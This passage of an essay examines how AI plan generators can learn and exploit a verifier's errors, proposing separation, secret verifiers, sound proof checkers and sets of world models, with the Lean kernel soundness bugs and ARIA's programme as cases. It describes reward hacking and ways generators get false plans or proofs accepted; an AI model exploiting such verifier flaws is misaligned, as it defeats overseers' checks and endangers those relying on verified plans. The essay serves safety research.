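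But many flaws won't be new. Engineers rarely write a simulator from scratch, and this one might take its power-station data, including the wrong ramp rate, from a version that has been online since 2019. The relevant date is when the flaw first appeared anywhere the model could have read about it. The model also has to stay cut off from information about the verifier afterwards. That information can reach it if it searches the web while writing plans, or if an engineer who knows the simulator writes its prompt.

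The drawback is that the generator becomes outdated. An operator who has used the same verifier for three years must use a model at least that old, and goes without any capabilities that newer models have added.

### One verifier for training and another for deciding

Engineers can train the generator as much as they like if a different verifier makes the final decision. Training will then reward exploits of the training verifier, but the deciding verifier will reject those that depend on errors it doesn't share. The more errors the two verifiers share, the weaker this protection is. In the earlier example, where their errors had a correlation of 0.5, the second verifier still accepted about half of the first one's errors.

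Engineers can reduce the overlap by splitting the data behind the two verifiers, although each verifier then learns from less data. Splitting by source isolates errors better than splitting at random. Suppose 1,000 of the operator's records take their ramp rate from the wrong data sheet. If the engineers assign records at random, both verifiers will almost certainly receive hundreds of the wrong ones. If one verifier instead uses manufacturers' data sheets and the other uses measurements taken at the stations, the error enters only one of them. This requires two sources, and many quantities have only one.

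Neither measure prevents leakage through tuning, because engineers who see the deciding verifier reject last night's plan will probably adjust the prompt this morning.

### A secret verifier with a limited life

The operator can limit this leak by keeping the deciding verifier's code, data and scores secret, releasing only its verdicts, and replacing it after a certain amount of use. In the earlier example, with 16 candidates and a p of one in a million, the max-information bound on the risk, $n\,2^k\,p$, stays below 1% if k, the number of bits the engineers have learned from the secret verifier, is at most 9.

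How soon the secret verifier reaches the 9-bit limit depends on how much each of its decisions reveals. If it picks the best of 16 plans every evening, each choice reveals up to 4 bits, and the operator should replace it after two evenings. If the training verifier picks the plan and the secret verifier only accepts or rejects it, each verdict reveals at most 1 bit, so the operator can use the same secret verifier for nine evenings.

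The operator does much better with a stricter rule, which retires the secret verifier at its first rejection or after any failure on the real grid. While the verifier is in use, the engineers see only acceptances, so they could have planned every response in advance. Their choices therefore carry no information about the verifier's errors into the evening's decision. On any evening, the chance that the verifier is still in use and the 16 plans include an exploit is at most 16 in a million, which adds up to less than 0.6% over a year.

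However, this rule uses up verifiers quickly. A verifier that rejects 1% of plans lasts 100 evenings on average, and its replacement must not have the same flaws. Secrecy also keeps outsiders from finding and reporting flaws.

A record of every verdict, training run and configuration is needed to show that a training run didn't use the deciding verifier and to count the bits that reached the engineers, though keeping the record doesn't block any leak. It also doesn't cover what was in a model's pretraining data or what engineers would have tried if earlier scores had been different. Some 2026 tools may make the information it does cover easier to collect. Nora Ammann now directs Safeguarded AI, the ARIA programme that Dalrymple started, and her May 2026 revision of his thesis describes infrastructure that would save both failed and successful paths in AI agents' searches for proofs.

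### Can a generator do without the best feedback?

The main objection to separation is that a generator that gets no feedback from the best available verifier may be too weak to be useful. Independence may keep exploits rare, but if good plans are even rarer, a search will usually find exploits first.

One reply is that a generator can learn most of the skill from a worse verifier. In the study of leaky test suites, models trained with a few tests per task did almost as well on new tasks as models trained with many more. In the rubric experiments, however, the model trained with the weak medical grader lost part of its gain as training continued. Both studies used small models, and neither shows how much feedback a very difficult task requires.

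Another reply is that the best verifier is often too expensive to train on. In their survey of robot verifiers, Wan and colleagues found that as verdicts become cheaper, earlier and more frequent, a high score becomes weaker evidence that the robot did the task. Human judgments are closest to the intended task, but they are slow and costly. A robot's designers will therefore do most of their training with cheaper verifiers, and may lose little by keeping human judgment for the final decision. However, designers routinely train the cheaper verifiers on human verdicts. They would need to change this practice, because if the same people also make the final decisions, the generator can learn their mistakes through those verifiers.

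These replies are weakest where the best verifier also takes little compute to run. A proof checker can check millions of attempted proofs this way, and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 learned partly from its own checked proofs. But there is a good argument that nobody needs to withhold anything when the verifier is a proof checker.

### When the origin of a proof doesn't matter

A proof checker is *sound* if it accepts a proof only when the statement follows from the axioms. A sound checker accepts no proof of a false statement, no matter who or what wrote it. The probability p of an accepted false proof is therefore zero, and so is the bound $n\,2^k\,p$ for every n and k. A generator trained on a billion of the checker's verdicts has become very good at finding proofs that pass, but all of those proofs are valid.

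Dalrymple relied on this property from the start. *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, which he wrote as davidad, proposes using highly capable AI heuristics that can affect only how much computation checking takes, not whether it is correct. One method it names is branch-and-bound. Suppose the operator wants to prove that a power line never exceeds 100% of its capacity for any demand between 40 and 60 gigawatts. The checker computes a load that the line provably can't exceed anywhere in this range and gets 108%, which is inconclusive. It then splits the range at 50 gigawatts and gets 96% for the lower half and 103% for the upper. Splitting the upper half again gives 98% and 99%, which completes the proof. The AI system only suggests where to split. Bad or even malicious suggestions lead to more splits but can't make a bound wrong.

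If the search runs out of time, there is no certificate and the operator doesn't use the plan. Dalrymple applies the same reasoning to an AI system's motives. If a proof covers everything a policy could do in the world model, it rules out harmful behaviour there, whether it would have come from deception or poor generalization.

This argument seems right for pure mathematics, where people read the statement, accept the axioms and want nothing further from the proof. But a dispatch plan has to work on a real grid, so the world model must also be right about what the plan would do, and the specification must rule out every failure that matters. The plan that relies on the overrated gas station can have a flawless proof, and training on the checker's verdicts can make such plans more common. Dalrymple predicted in an early draft that if any of its main assumptions failed, the failure would be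 detectable before deployment. That is plausible when a proof search finds nothing, but much less so when the world model has an error that nobody has noticed.

Under the revised thesis, people rely more on the specifications and the assumptions around them as proof search grows, and should audit these carefully. People and AI systems should also write the world models and specifications together. If the same AI system drafts the world model and writes the plans, or if two systems that share training data do so, the same misconceptions may appear in both. With a sound checker, engineers don't need to worry about where proofs come from, but they still need the world model and specification to have different errors from the plan generator.

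### Two faults in Lean's kernel

The argument also depends on the checker's code being correct. In July 2026, the developers of the proof assistant Lean fixed two faults that could make its kernel accept a proof of any statement, including a false one. DeepSeek's false proofs never reached the kernel, so they were not evidence against it.

According to the release notes of Lean (2026), Patrick Hulin found one of them with help from GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and the developers released a fix on 22 July. Exploiting it required a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel, and such a program already had more direct ways to get bad proofs accepted. The fault did not affect Comparator, the tool the developers recommend for checking proofs from untrusted sources.

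The fault they fixed on 28 July was more serious because it worked even against Comparator, according to Lean's notes for that release. The developers' account, quoted in skybrian's forum post *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, describes how it was found. Ramana Kumar had used AI assistance to produce a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, and had published it. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the fault. The developers had a fix ready within an hour.

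The false disproof had also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker written in a different programming language. That version still had a fault, unrelated to the kernel's, that nanoda's maintainers had only just fixed, and the disproof exploited both faults.

In early June, a presentation by Lean listed the advantages of independent kernels, one of which is that disagreement between them exposes bugs neither would catch alone. That still holds, and the developers concluded that checking with an independent kernel works if users keep both programs up to date. But unrelated faults give much less protection against a proof that someone has searched for. If each checker accepted one false proof in a million, and the errors were independent, both would accept only one in a trillion. But a search that can query both checkers, or use information about both faults, may succeed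 if just one such proof exists.

Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence, but he couldn't rule out that the AI model had seen the public report of nanoda's fault. If it had, this would be a real case of a bug report helping a generator get past a verifier.

A third checker, Lean4Lean, had the same fault as the official kernel because its code for handling the relevant definitions was ported from the kernel's. *Lean4Lean* (2024) describes a checker written in Lean itself, which allows its developers to prove parts of it correct. That work had already exposed one soundness bug, but the partial proofs were less useful here than nanoda's separate origin.

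Lean's release of 10 August fixed another soundness bug that affected people who used Comparator without an external checker. Lean's September release fixed three soundness issues that AI adversarial testing had found, though some may be the same as August's. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) reported a fault outside the kernel that made Lean mark a nonsensical proof as correct.

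People found these kernel faults, often with AI help, and reported them, so these cases don't show that any generator learned to exploit one through training. But if a generator had happened on one of these false proofs during training, an affected checker would have rewarded it. A false step deep inside the certificate for tomorrow's dispatch plan also might not attract the immediate attention that a false disproof of a famous conjecture does.

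### Hardening the verifier

Engineers can also accept that the generator will learn about the verifier, and try to reduce the errors it could exploit. In adversarial retraining, they search for exploits, label them correctly, retrain the verifier on them, and repeat. Dalrymple's early draft applies this to the world model. It includes AI services that look for events the model allows but that would greatly surprise people, and others that look for outcomes that satisfy the specification but people would strongly disapprove of.

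Adversarial retraining gives no guarantee about exploits that nobody has found. Two teams that search separately can at least estimate how many remain. Suppose one team finds 20 exploits, the other finds 15, and 5 are on both lists. The second team found a quarter of the first team's exploits. If it also found a quarter of all exploits, there are 60 in total, and 30 are still undiscovered. The true total is probably higher, because both teams tend to find the easy ones.

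An early revision of Dalrymple's ARIA thesis broadened the programme to include estimates with only asymptotic guarantees of correctness, if they incorporated adversarial training. Such a guarantee applies only in the limit and doesn't bound the current verifier's error, so the generator's history matters again.

Another way to harden a verifier is to update it along with the generator, using new judgments of the generator's latest outputs. Wan and colleagues describe PEBBLE, a method that trains a robot's policy with a reward model learned from human comparisons and rescores the stored experience whenever the reward model changes. Otherwise, the policy would keep learning from outdated scores. But rescoring doesn't undo what the policy has already learned. In experiments by Wolf and colleagues, restarting the generator from its original weights worked much better than continuing from the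 previous round.

At best, each update makes the verifier accurate on the outputs that people have judged. Engineers then train a new generator against it, and this generator may produce outputs that nobody has judged, so any guarantee of the verifier's accuracy covers only the previous generator. To get a guarantee for the final generator, engineers have to stop training and check a random sample of its outputs.

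### Requiring a plan to pass every model in a set

The most ambitious form of hardening replaces the single world model with a large set of them. A plan passes only if the checker can prove that its probability of harm is small under every model m in the set M:

$$\max_{m\in M}P_m(\text{harm})\le\varepsilon.$$

If the real grid behaves like one of these models, the plan's real risk is at most ε, however the generator came to propose it. Dalrymple's draft uses convex sets, which contain every probabilistic mixture of their members. These mixtures don't raise the maximum risk, because the risk under a mixture is a weighted average of its members' risks.

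Suppose the data sheet lists the gas station as able to raise its output by 12 megawatts per minute, and the engineers require every plan to work at any rate from 6 to 12. The evening peak needs 240 more megawatts within 20 minutes. The station could supply all of that at 12 but only half at 6, so an acceptable plan has to keep 120 megawatts in reserve elsewhere. If the real rate is 8, the plan holds 40 megawatts more than it needed. But no amount of training can produce an accepted plan that relies on the data sheet's figure. If the real rate is 5, however, the real grid is outside the set of models, and the same plan can fall 20 megawatts short. The guarantee would also fail if the station and its backup depended on one gas pipeline and every model in the set left the pipeline out.

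The set doesn't have to contain an exact model of the real grid. If one of the models gives every event a probability within δ of its real probability under a given plan, the real risk is at most ε + δ. But δ depends on the plan. A model may be very accurate for ordinary plans and badly wrong for the unusual ones that a trained generator proposes, so δ has to be small for every plan that the checker might accept.

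A commenter on Dalrymple's draft, summarizing part of the design, said the central hope was that for any dangerous policy, some model in the set would reveal the danger. The commenter also warned that anything capable of finding an acceptable policy puts adversarial pressure on the theorem. Much of the difficulty is in choosing a set wide enough to exclude dangerous policies but narrow enough that some useful policy still passes. According to the commenter, Dalrymple agreed that a much smaller example should be able to demonstrate this, and said it was on his list.

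### What ARIA and Comparator separate

ARIA's £59 million programme, which Dalrymple launched and which runs until the end of 2027, has since moved away from its plan for a gatekeeper around frontier models. The revised thesis says that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely and that AI has progressed faster than expected. The programme now aims to let large numbers of AI agents produce formally verified software, hardware designs and control systems. ARIA moved £18 million from fine-tuning machine-learning models to building verification tools. The programme's web page lists eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million in funding and says that ARIA dropped a planned second call for applications to physical systems. The thesis still lists electricity dispatch as a possible use.

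The new design brings the generator and checker closer together. The thesis suggests running the checker alongside the language model that generates candidates and using counterexamples from failed attempts to guide the next round of search. This makes sense if the checker is sound. To protect against errors in the world model, the thesis proposes monitoring whether real observations fit it. On the grid, such a monitor could detect that the gas power station was ramping more slowly than any model allowed.

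ARIA separates the people who build verified systems from those who attack them. In its call for proposals under the programme Dalrymple began, "blue teams" write security-critical software with machine-checked proofs that rest on stated assumptions about what an attacker can do. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* lists separate funding of £2–3 million for a red team that tests systems with AI tools. Such a team can find attacks that the assumptions left out and that no proof would reveal.

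Comparator enforces a narrower separation. According to Lean's documentation, the person who wants a theorem proved writes the statement and lists the permitted axioms, and the untrusted party submits a proof in a separate file. This prevents the generator from changing the statement, but it doesn't restrict what the generator learned from earlier Lean checks. The documentation's example configuration also leaves the nanoda checker switched off.

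The table shows how far each proposal closes the four routes by which a generator can learn a verifier's errors. For proposals with separate verifiers, these are the errors of the verifier that makes the final decision. Sound checkers, hardened verifiers and sets of world models leave every route open, but reduce the number of errors the generator could learn.

| Proposal | Training | Repeated filtering | Developer tuning | Pretraining data |
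|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator older than the verifier | Closed | Closed | Open for prompts and settings | Closed for new flaws only |
| Separate verifiers for training and deciding | Closed except for shared errors | Closed except for shared errors | Open if engineers see the final verdicts | Open |
| Splitting the data behind them | Fewer shared errors | Fewer shared errors | Open | Open |
| Secret verifier, replaced after use | Closed except for shared errors | Closed except for shared errors | Limited to a few bits | Closed except for flaws described elsewhere |
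| Complete records | Open but countable | Open but countable | Partly countable | Open |
| Sound checker, hardened verifier or set of models | Open | Open | Open | Open |
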